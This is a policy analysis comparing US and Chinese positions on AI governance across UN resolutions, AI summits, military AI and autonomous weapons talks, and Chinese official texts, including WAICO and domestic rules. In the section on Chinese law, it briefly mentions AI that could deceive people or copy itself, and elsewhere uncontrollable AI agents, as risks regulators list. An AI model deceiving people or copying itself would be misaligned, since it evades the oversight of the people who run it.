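The United States and China have taken positions on AI far more often in multilateral forums than in talks with each other. The table lists 17 decisions since 2023. None of the texts is a treaty. "Joined consensus" means the text passed without a vote because nobody objected.

| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
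| Feb 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Signed | Signed |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Nov 2023 | UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Abstained |
| Mar 2024 | General Assembly resolution 78/265 | Led it | Joined consensus |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministers' statement on AI safety | Signed | Did not sign |
| Jul 2024 | General Assembly resolution 78/311 | Joined consensus | Led it |
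| Sep 2024 | Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | Signed | Did not sign |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | Did not sign | Signed |
| Aug 2025 | Resolution creating the UN panel and Dialogue | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Dec 2025 | Resolution on autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained |
| Dec 2025 | Resolution on military AI | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Dec 2025 | Resolution on AI in nuclear command | Against | Did not oppose |
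| Feb 2026 | Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Feb 2026 | Appointment of the UN panel's members | Against | Supported |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Sep 2026 | G20 ministers' statement on innovation | Joined | Joined |
| Sep 2026 | Geneva expert text on autonomous weapons | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |

Joe Biden's administration accepted all seven texts that came up during its term. Donald Trump's administration has rejected six of the ten that have come up since then. China has not voted against any of the 17, but it abstains on texts it dislikes or leaves them unsigned.

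### The AI summits

The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They resolved to identify the risks together and support research on them, but set no limits or deadlines. The declaration had one practical result, an international scientific report on AI safety, for which the US and Chinese governments both nominated advisers.

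At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries promised to work out thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks unless its developer reduced them, and to have proposals ready for the following summit. The United States signed the statement. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign, and gave no detailed public reason. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), did sign a separate set of safety commitments for developers at the same summit, so at least one Chinese developer accepted the idea of thresholds.

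The two countries reversed positions at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed the statement with about 60 others and the United States refused. The statement contained little about thresholds. It called for open, inclusive and sustainable AI, and for governments to avoid market concentration. Vice-President Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain also refused to sign, partly because it thought the text did too little to address national security.

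Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. It called for secure and trustworthy AI and listed voluntary projects that countries could join. Michael Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI at the same event, but the US government evidently saw no contradiction in signing a declaration that set no binding rules.

### The General Assembly

The United States proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. China News Service reported that resolution 78/265, adopted by consensus on 21 March 2024, required AI systems to be people-centred throughout their design and use. The resolution covers only civilian AI. Its strongest passage asks countries to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. China still co-sponsored the resolution. Nobody checks whether countries comply, and the Chinese government doesn't accept that its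 surveillance systems break human rights law.

China's own resolution, 78/311, followed in July. It called on richer countries to help poorer ones build AI capacity and called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase Chinese diplomats could cite against US chip controls. The Biden administration joined the consensus but tightened those controls five months later.

That September both countries also accepted the Global Digital Compact, which called for a UN scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel reviews research and reports on it every year, but it may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject, first met in Geneva in July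 2026. Its chairs write a summary, so neither country had anything to sign.

By February 2026, the United States had decided to oppose the appointment of the panel's 40 members. It requested a recorded vote in the Assembly and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay also voting against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and told the UN to return to its core work of peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. China's delegate wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. American allies including South Korea, Australia and Israel joined a European Union statement welcoming the panel.

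More countries side with the United States when a resolution's sponsor is less popular. In November 2026 Russia proposed a resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI, and a committee approved it by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from the European Union, Britain and Canada as well as the United States. Canada objected mainly on procedural grounds, while the United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

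China has also used the Assembly to contest export controls. In autumn 2026, for the fourth time since 2021, it proposed a resolution on the peaceful use of technology. The text urges countries to avoid restrictions inconsistent with their international obligations, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. The full Assembly had passed it by 4 December, when CGTN reported that the foreign ministry said technological barriers go against what people want. The United States voted against the first version in 2021. It doesn't accept that its controls break any obligation, so even a large majority for this wording would not resolve the dispute.

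### Military AI

Both governments backed away over the course of three summits on the responsible use of AI in warfare. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, both signed a general call to use military AI responsibly. The United States then launched its own political declaration on the subject, which China never joined.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, issued a somewhat more specific "blueprint for action." It said that humans should stay in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons and that AI should not help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. Two months later in Lima, however, Xi and Biden agreed on a similar principle about nuclear weapons. Beijing may have preferred to make that promise directly to Washington, from which it could expect something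 in return.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration. The United States and China were not among them. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes the American refusal to fear that rules would slow the armed forces' use of AI and erode their lead. It also suggests that the United States doesn't want to write standards alongside countries such as China. This is an outside analyst's interpretation, but it fits what American diplomats have said at the UN.

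The clearest American reversal was on a military AI resolution sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States voted for it in 2024 and against a similar text in 2025 (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The General Assembly adopted the 2025 text by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi also opposed (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China was not among the opponents or the five countries that abstained, so it almost certainly voted in favour.

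The main new request in the 2025 text was for three days of informal discussion in Geneva. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025) gives the secretariat's cost estimates, totalling about $78,000. The Dutch delegate said the sponsors did not presume a fixed endpoint. Mexico and Egypt voted in favour but complained that the text was too weak on human control.

The American delegate nevertheless told the meeting that the resolution risked "centralized control" over a critical technology and over American soldiers. She said deciding the future of AI at the UN would be a gross violation of sovereignty, and that human rights law had no place in the subject. But she said the United States would welcome talks with other nations outside the UN.

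The separate votes on 14 of the draft resolution's paragraphs suggest that the forum mattered more than the content. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that three paragraphs received no votes against them in the committee, although five countries voted against the whole draft. The paragraph with the most votes against it, four, set out the arrangements for the three-day meeting.

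A companion resolution demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). This is wider than the Lima promise, which covered the decision to use a weapon. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that did not vote against it; the United States, Russia, Britain and France all did.

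All of those four except Russia had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, so their opposition does not mean they want machines to control them. They probably objected to the text's call for the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and to being told how to run their arsenals by an Assembly whose members mostly have none. Because these four opposed the text, China did not have to.

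American hostility to UN work on AI also has limits. In the summer of 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute opened a centre on AI, peace and security, and its director said that all five nuclear powers had helped fund it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The centre produces research and voluntary guidelines, so a government can fund it without accepting any binding rules.

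### Autonomous weapons and China's definition

An autonomous weapon, in the usual sense, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. For more than a decade, countries have met in Geneva to discuss restricting such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus.

In 2023 supporters of faster progress also took the issue of autonomous weapons to the General Assembly. The committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution that asked only for countries' views and a report, and the United Nations record lists China among eight abstentions. The 2024 version opened talks in New York to every country, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The 2025 version urged the treaty's members to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations".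 The United States, which had voted for the 2023 text, voted against this one, and China abstained again.

The Biden administration had not wanted a binding treaty on these weapons either. It argued that the existing laws of war were enough if armed forces applied them properly. Under Trump, the US became less willing to discuss the matter at the UN, which is a smaller change than the votes suggest.

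China sounds more favourable to a treaty. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", but gives no test for when that will be. China first wants agreement on what counts as such a weapon and on what a treaty would regulate. The statement also calls the Geneva treaty the most appropriate forum. But the 2025 resolution sent most of the work to that forum, so the choice of forum doesn't explain why China abstained.

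The definition does much to explain China's position. In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, China listed five characteristics that a lethal autonomous weapon should have:

1. It is lethal.
2. It acts without human control throughout its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills or maims regardless of conditions and targets.
5. It can learn on its own and extend its abilities beyond what people expect.

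A weapon must have all of these characteristics to meet the definition. A drone that hunts for tanks and chooses which to destroy would fall outside it if its operator could call it off, and also because it attacks tanks rather than everything it meets. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so they already forbid a weapon with the fourth characteristic. Few generals would want a weapon that could turn on their own troops and could not be shut off, so China would give up almost nothing by banning it.

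In a second paper in 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have these features, and acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them. China had also said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

A narrow ban that the major powers accept might be worth more than a broad one they ignore, and negotiators could extend it later. Requiring that people be able to stop a weapon would also matter in practice, because jamming can cut a drone off from its operator. But China's definition uses that requirement only to decide which weapons to ban, and it would still allow a weapon that nobody could stop if the weapon distinguished between targets.

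The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons is broad enough to include the tank-hunting drone, but American policy doesn't ban any of the weapons it covers. The policy requires senior officials to review some of them and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which commanders can interpret as they see fit. Neither this policy nor the ban China proposes, which would cover a very small class of weapons, would stop the autonomous weapons that armies are buying now.

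In September 2026 the Geneva expert group agreed on a text by consensus among 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Any member could have blocked the text, so both the United States and China must have found it at least tolerable. In November, delegates at the treaty's review conference faced the harder decision of whether to turn the text into law. Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", but they agreed to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia for diluting the agreement, which left open whether any future measures would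 be binding.

While those two resist, China can support an eventual treaty without much risk of having to sign one. If they change their minds, China can still block a treaty in its preferred forum, which decides by consensus.

### The G20 and other economic forums

Trump's government is more willing to sign AI texts in economic forums than in others. In his first term, at Osaka in June 2019, he and Xi both endorsed the G20's non-binding principles for "human-centred" and trustworthy AI. American policy has therefore changed between Trump's two terms as well as between parties. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg over a dispute with South Africa, while China joined a leaders' declaration that included a passage on AI. Three weeks earlier, both countries had endorsed a voluntary AI initiative at the APEC meeting in South Korea.

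The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026 and so could set the agenda. The ministers' September statement supports innovation and contains no restrictions on developers. Chinese officials have no difficulty with it because China's AI Plus initiative has the same aim. The two governments agree easily on AI's economic benefits as long as the discussion does not include chips.

### Common ground or cheap signatures

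One argument for optimism is that the two countries have repeatedly accepted the same language on human control, safety and help for poorer countries. In 2024 each let the General Assembly adopt the other's resolution without a vote, though it could have forced one. Diplomats writing a bilateral text could reuse sentences that both governments have already approved in the Bletchley Declaration or resolution 78/265 and save months of drafting.

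Sceptics argue that governments sign only texts that don't constrain them, and China's record fits this view well. China signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul statement, in which ministers promised risk thresholds. It signed the text agreed in The Hague but not the more precise blueprint that followed, and it has abstained on autonomous weapons resolutions even when they required little. The texts that both countries accepted set no limits on models or weapons and provide for no inspections or penalties.

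Since 2025, a wish to avoid burdensome commitments has explained the American record less well. That wish would not have given the United States a reason to oppose a three-day meeting or a panel that cannot prescribe policy. The Trump administration was refusing the UN a role, and it was willing to accept diplomatic damage to do so, including a vote in which almost none of its allies joined it. It has accepted equally weak texts in New Delhi and at the G20. It may have opposed the meeting as a first step towards burdensome rules, as its delegate said, but its objection would then have been to what might follow rather than to the text.

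Votes are therefore a poor guide to what either country would accept in a bilateral agreement. The US may oppose a UN resolution because it rejects the forum. According to Bessent, Trump agreed at the Shenzhen summit to human involvement in military decisions, less than a year after his diplomats opposed the UN resolutions on the subject. China's votes in favor may show only that it expected the texts to require nothing of it. China's refusal to join the ministers' statement in Seoul is better evidence, because that was the only summit text in which countries promised to define a dangerous model. The Trump administration has not offered to revive it.

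## What Chinese official texts do and do not commit to

Because Chinese officials choose the wording, the texts China writes itself are a better guide to what it will promise than its UN votes, which show what it will accept from others. The main texts are the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, a plan for AI capacity-building from September 2024, and two documents from the World AI Conference, held yearly in Shanghai: the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). China has also ratified a treaty that founds an international organisation. Each of these can be judged by who is bound, to do what, by when, and who checks.

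### A spokesman's answer, clause by clause

The four questions can be applied to a short text. On 28 September 2026, four days after Trump and Xi met in Washington, a reporter from the Turkish agency Anadolu asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the new AI dialogue. Xinhua's Japanese service carried his reply, which had three main clauses.

| Clause | Who is bound | To do what | By when | Who checks |
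|---|---|---|---|---|
| China has always taken part in AI governance constructively and responsibly | Nobody; this describes the past | Nothing | No date | Nobody |
| China values the UN's central role and advocates a just and equitable system | Nobody in particular | Build a system that the clause doesn't describe | No date | Nobody |
| China is ready to keep communicating with the United States through frameworks such as the AI dialogue | The Chinese government | Keep talking | No date | Nobody, though Washington would notice if China stopped |

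Only the last clause concerns China's own future conduct, and it expresses willingness, which can depend on what the other side does. Two days earlier Xinhua had given November as the month for the next exchange, but Guo didn't repeat it. The Japanese version also includes the words "such as", so trade talks that touched on AI would satisfy it. In the English version printed by The Express Tribune, Guo mentions only the dialogue. He named no subjects for it, though the same article lists some that Bessent thought the talks might cover, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of biological and cyber weapons to non-state groups.

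A spokesman has no authority to make new commitments, so readers should not expect his remarks to go much beyond existing policy. The longer texts should be read more strictly, because officials had months to draft them.

### Strong verbs and missing subjects

Chinese drafters use 将 ("will") after a named subject to make a promise, and 愿 ("is ready to") to offer something without quite promising it. They use 应 or 应当 ("should") to set a standard for everyone, and 支持, 呼吁 and 反对 ("support", "call on" and "oppose") to give an opinion about what others do.

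English translators preserve most of these distinctions, but many sentences in Chinese political prose have no subject, so translators have to supply one. Xi's first recommendation in his July 2026 speech begins 坚持开放共赢, literally "adhere to openness and win-win" (People's Daily, 2026). The official English translation adds both "we" and "should", giving "we should adhere to the principle of openness and win-win". A Chinese ministry official may take the original as an instruction, while a foreign minister reading the English will take it as a suggestion to the world.

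The table compares the texts. The clause in each row is the most definite one, which isn't always about safety.

| Text | Who speaks | Most definite clause | Main verbs | Number or date for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | Chinese government | Suppliers of AI to other countries should strictly obey their laws | Should, support, oppose | None |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | A conference | Humans will always decide and supervise | Agree, advocate, will | None |
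| Capacity plan, September 2024 | Chinese government | China will train people from developing countries | Will, is ready to | Ten programmes by the end of 2025 |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | A conference | Countries should share information about threats | Should, promote, explore | None |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Xi | China will provide training, AI centres and weather warnings | Will, should | 5,000 places and 30 countries in five years |
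| Chair's Statement, July 2026 | A conference | Leading companies should deploy frontier models safely | Should | None |

None of the six creates a duty to report to anyone.

Most of the Initiative's eleven points are about what "we should" do. The clause on exports is firmer because it applies specifically to anyone who supplies AI products or services abroad. The Chinese text adds that these suppliers should accept the other country's legal jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖), which the official English omits. A Brazilian regulator could quote the Chinese version to a Chinese company that contested a fine, but it would add little in court because Brazilian law already applies in Brazil.

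On safety, the Initiative asks developers to keep AI under human control and to build technology that people can review, monitor and trace. It also has the only clause in the series about a global regulator. In that clause, China supports discussions within the UN framework on setting up an international body to govern AI, but does not commit to supporting the body itself.

The Shanghai Declaration has much stronger verbs. Its participants "agree" to stop terrorists and criminal gangs from using AI illegally, and they "will" do many other things. But a conference issued the declaration without a list of signatories, so readers cannot tell which governments "we" covers. The Bletchley Declaration, by contrast, names every country that joined it. China has therefore used weaker verbs on safety in the text that it alone is responsible for than in the Shanghai Declaration, which no particular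 government is responsible for.

The Action Plan came out of the following year's conference and has the same difficulty. Its thirteen points range from electricity supply to the use of AI in government offices. The point on safety calls on countries to assess risks promptly, build a system for testing them, share information about threats and develop emergency responses. The incident channel with the United States has a similar purpose. The plan doesn't specify who would send such information, who would receive it, or how serious a threat would have to be before it was reported.

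The plan's opening is also more careful than speeches by Chinese diplomats, who call AI the common wealth of humanity. The opening says only that AI "can also be an international public good", which leaves AI's owners to decide whether it becomes one.

### The 2026 statement and frontier models

The Chair's Statement of July 2026 is the closest thing to a successor to the Action Plan. It is the host's summary of a meeting with participants from more than 100 countries and international organisations. Participants don't have to approve a chair's statement, so a government that disliked a passage can later say that it never agreed to it.

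Eight of the statement's fifteen points deal mainly with growth, data, energy, trade, standards, jobs and help for poorer countries. Point 8 matters most for the rivalry. It warns that advances in frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It says the "global leading AI enterprises" should therefore develop the technology prudently, fit large language models with the necessary guardrails, deploy frontier models safely and guard against systemic risks.

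The 2026 text is more precise about who should act than the Initiative, which addressed developers in general. Anthropic's Mythos probably contributed to the concern about infrastructure. The request burdens China, the host, less than the United States, because the strongest models were American. But it also applies to Chinese companies, and Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 the day before the conference opened.

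The clause is fairly clear on the first of the four questions and weak on the rest. "Leading enterprises" is a recognisable group, even without a list. But each company can interpret "prudence" and "necessary" for itself, the clause sets no date, and nobody checks compliance. A company could therefore claim to have complied after very little safety testing.

The word "must" appears only twice in the fifteen points. One use concerns giving priority to training AI professionals. The other is in the statement that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, "must operate with clearly defined decision-making authority", as well as boundaries and ways to trace their actions and raise an alert. The subject of that sentence is the agent, so it places no duty on the developer that builds the agent or the business that deploys it.

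Point ten calls for crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale", in a sentence about terrorists, extremists and organised crime. It does not specify whether the UN, a new body or governments would run this, or whether it would also cover accidents not involving criminals. The only passage calling for urgent action is about the uneven distribution of resources and power, and it does not mention dangerous models.

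Yao Xu, a scholar at Fudan University, is more impressed and thinks the fifteen propositions together build a new framework for governing AI, according to *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026), from the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG). The propositions cover most of the subjects a framework would need, but a foreign government would have trouble finding a sentence it could quote to hold China to any of them.

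### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) differs in kind because it rests on a treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. Xi took the proposal to the APEC summit in South Korea that November. By June 2026, when the government published a white paper on making global governance more just, CGAIG's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) described preparations for the body.

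Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, to promote cooperation on AI and its governance and to steer the technology in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. The organisation is outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony (Caixin Global, 2026). The body that China had been willing to discuss in 2023 was to be part of the UN system.

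**Members.** Besides China, the 29 original signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos, Ethiopia, Cameroon and Venezuela. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, bringing the total to 37. CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the eight as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November, the foreign ministry counted 38 signatories.

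CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) describes the original 29 as countries of the Global South, though few people would put Russia or Belarus in that group. A commentary from Ludovika, the Hungarian public service university, argues that the organisation may have been designed on the assumption that the Global North will stay away. China is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier. A safety rule adopted by WAICO would therefore restrain Chinese developers and no American ones, which gives China a reason not to propose one there.

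SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a Council that makes WAICO's decisions and may admit observers, and a Secretariat that carries out those decisions. RCC lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source software. None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect a laboratory, demand information or penalise a member.

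A council's decisions don't necessarily bind its members. The UN Security Council can bind UN members because they all agree in the Charter to carry out its decisions. Most international organisations' councils control a budget and a work programme, and can only make recommendations on other matters. SESEC compares WAICO to the Global Partnership on AI, a grouping of mostly rich countries that sponsors research and advice, and the published descriptions of WAICO suggest about the same level of ambition.

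The Chair's Statement lists respect for sovereignty and for the diversity of civilisations among WAICO's fundamental principles. A member that didn't want inspectors could cite both principles, although inspection is compatible with sovereignty when a state consents to it, as most governments have done for their nuclear plants.

On 17 July Xi told the conference that WAICO "has come into being", but China had not yet ratified the agreement establishing it. A treaty binds a state only once the state has ratified it and it has entered into force. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, which Xinhua published in full. The decision contains no reservation, so China accepted the agreement as signed. It does not specify when the agreement takes effect.

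Three days later Guo said that China was the first country to ratify. According to Xinhua's report of his press conference, he still spoke of preparing to set up the organisation and of moving it towards actual operation. As of 5 December, no public announcement showed that WAICO had begun work. Until it does, China's legal duty is limited to doing nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose, as it is for any state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force.

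Going by the official accounts, membership would oblige China to host the organisation's headquarters, take part in its Council and cooperate towards its aims. A host country also normally gives international staff legal immunity and often pays a large share of the costs. These obligations would be binding, but none would apply to the work of Chinese laboratories.

The official summary of the WAICO agreement includes no sum of money. China has written much more exact treaties when it wanted to. The 2015 articles of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it also founded, required it to subscribe almost $30 billion of capital and gave it about a quarter of the votes.

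Some observers think the influence matters more than the duties. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) writes that becoming the world's norm-setter for AI would be "no small feat". WAICO is also most likely to affect safety through standards. If its Council adopted a common test for dangerous abilities, and members required any AI system their ministries bought to pass it, Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to comply, even without inspectors or penalties. So far, WAICO seems likely to focus on other work. Guo said in November that it would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, and Kazakhstan has offered to host a regional office.

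### Promises to give and requests to others

Across all these texts, China has committed itself to the following:

- By July 2031 it will provide the training places, AI centres and weather warnings that Xi announced in Shanghai. These followed the ten training programmes it had promised for 2024 and 2025.
- It will be a member of WAICO and its host, once the agreement is in force.
- It is ready to go on talking to the United States.

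The WAICO commitment is the only one in law, and the one on aid is the easiest to check. No text appoints anyone to count the training places, but the countries that receive them can count them, and China would be embarrassed if it provided fewer than it pledged. What counts as a "place" is still open to question, because the pledge covers both training and seminars, and a place at a two-day seminar would count the same as one on a year-long course.

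The aid also leaves out what some recipients most want. Caixin Global reports that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the Shanghai conference for broader access to advanced models and computing power. Guterres also asked for affordable computing, and for mutually recognised governance standards on model testing, risk identification and liability. Xi's numbered pledges include neither models nor computing power, and China is itself short of computing power.

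China makes more requests of others than commitments of its own. Those about national security, exclusive groups and supply chains are plainly meant for Washington. China also wants all countries to have equal rights and rules and to fight criminal misuse together, and it wants companies to be prudent. Several of these requests also apply to China, since it is a major country with leading companies. But a request that applies to everyone doesn't require anyone to act first, and China has not written anywhere that it will comply even if the United States does not.

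### Training, inspection, disclosure and weapons

The texts are thinnest on the measures that would slow a race or make a dangerous model easier to stop.

| Subject | Nearest wording | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Leading companies should develop AI with prudence (2026) | A threshold of computing power or ability |
| Limits on deployment | Companies should deploy frontier models safely (2026) | A test to pass, or an authority that can stop a release |
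| Inspection | Developers should build AI that people can review, monitor and trace (2023) | An inspector, and a right of access |
| Disclosure of dangerous abilities | Countries should share information about threats (2025) | A duty to disclose, a recipient and a deadline |
| Military use | Major countries should be prudent and responsible (2023) | A forbidden weapon or use |

The wording on inspection is easy to overrate because it describes only a property of the technology. A model can be reviewable without anyone outside the company having the right to review it. China's domestic rules give its own regulators some rights of review, but give foreign governments none.

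Disclosure would be the easiest gap to fill. One sentence could commit each government to tell the others when a model shows a listed ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen. If the list were short, this would do little to slow China's growth or expose its secrets. Chinese officials may object that any list reveals what a country tests for, which is a reason to keep it short. The incident channel with the United States would need a similar list anyway.

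China's wording on military AI has weakened over time. In a 2021 position paper for the Geneva weapons talks, it asked countries, especially major ones, to develop military AI prudently and to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. The 2023 Initiative repeated the call for prudence but left out the request about military advantage. In July 2026, neither Xi's speech nor the Chair's Statement mentioned military AI. The Shanghai conference is a civilian event and China discusses weapons elsewhere, so the omission doesn't prove that its policy has changed. Still, there is less reason than in 2023 to hope that the main series of Chinese texts will lead to limits on military AI.

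American texts would fail most of the same tests. The Action Plan of July 2025 is better at naming the agency responsible for each task, but the tasks are domestic, and it offers other governments no limit on training, right of inspection or promise to disclose. Beijing asks for global rules but has not yet proposed one that it could break, whereas Washington openly rejects them.

### Whether principles come before rules

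Chinese writers reply that governments have to agree on principles before they can agree on rules. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), Yao writes that governance has been moving from principles towards mechanisms and projects since the 2025 plan. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) makes the same case in its subtitle, which refers to turning principles into more concrete action. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily cites the ratification as evidence, noting that China acted within four months of the signing, while the technology is speeding up and its governance remains fragmented.

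A vague agreement can still matter because binding limits can follow, as they did with the ozone layer. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which required them to cooperate on research and exchange information but did not limit any chemicals. Two and a half years later they signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century and report their figures every year. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban.

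Other factors helped the convention, however. The conference that adopted it also passed a resolution to start negotiating a protocol and, if possible, finish it in 1987. Two months after the signing, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Only a few companies made the gases, and the largest came to support regulation once it expected to be able to sell substitutes.

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the American, Chinese and Russian ones, agreed on eleven norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. One was that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly called on every country to follow the norms, but eleven years later they are still voluntary and have done little more than give Washington something to quote. In 2024 American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in the networks of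 American energy, water and transport companies so that they could sabotage them in a crisis, an accusation China denied.

AI looks more like hacking than like refrigerants, because the same skills can be used for attack and defence, violations are hard for outsiders to see, and no substitute would let a country give up powerful models without losing anything. The Chinese texts also include no date for negotiating limits, whereas the Vienna conference had one.

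Chinese official texts became firmer on aid and institutions between 2023 and 2026. On aid, they moved from a general call for assistance in 2023 to ten programmes in 2024 and 5,000 places in 2026. On institutions, a proposal in a speech became a ratified treaty in just over fifteen months.

The wording on risk has become more detailed and slightly less firm. In 2023 China called for countries to "carry out" the management of AI by level of risk, while the 2026 conference text called for them to "explore" it. The texts now also cover new subjects, including AI agents and frontier models, but add no new duties.

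China's support for open-source AI has also become more conditional. The Initiative called for making AI technologies available to the public on open-source terms. By 2026, China was calling for open-source work to be encouraged "in a responsible manner" and for companies' own choices to be respected. Beijing is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to open-weight models, which would go further. Government agencies have discussed these limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to a Financial Times report cited in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Safety advocates may welcome the limits, which would be the first restraint on Chinese companies to follow from this part of China's position. Countries that had joined WAICO to get open models would be among those harmed.

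## Whether each government's conduct matches its statements

A government's decision to delay a domestic company's best model is better evidence of what it wants than the texts it signs, because the delay sacrifices sales and perhaps part of a lead. China has many domestic AI rules, but most of the binding ones deal with content. The United States has few federal AI rules, yet in 2026 it did more in public to hold back its own companies' models than China did.

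### What Chinese law requires

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China but not systems that a laboratory uses only internally. Providers must use lawful training data and prevent output that, for example, incites subversion. If a service could shape public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

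A Chinese technical standard sets out how companies test their models. It lists 31 risks, including breaches of core socialist values, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model must answer at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 questions acceptably, and refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. Under the 2024 version, providers were also meant to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but there was no test for any of these. A model could also pass without being tested for its ability to hack into systems such as a bank's.

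| Measure | Main subject | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Content, data and public order | Yes, for public services |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Marking AI-made content | Yes |
| Ban on AI partners for minors, 2026 | Protecting children | Yes |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments, 2026 | State support and supervision | No new duties |
| AI Safety Governance Frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | All risks, including loss of control | No |
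| State-backed safety benchmark, 2026 | Content, deception, dangerous misuse | No |

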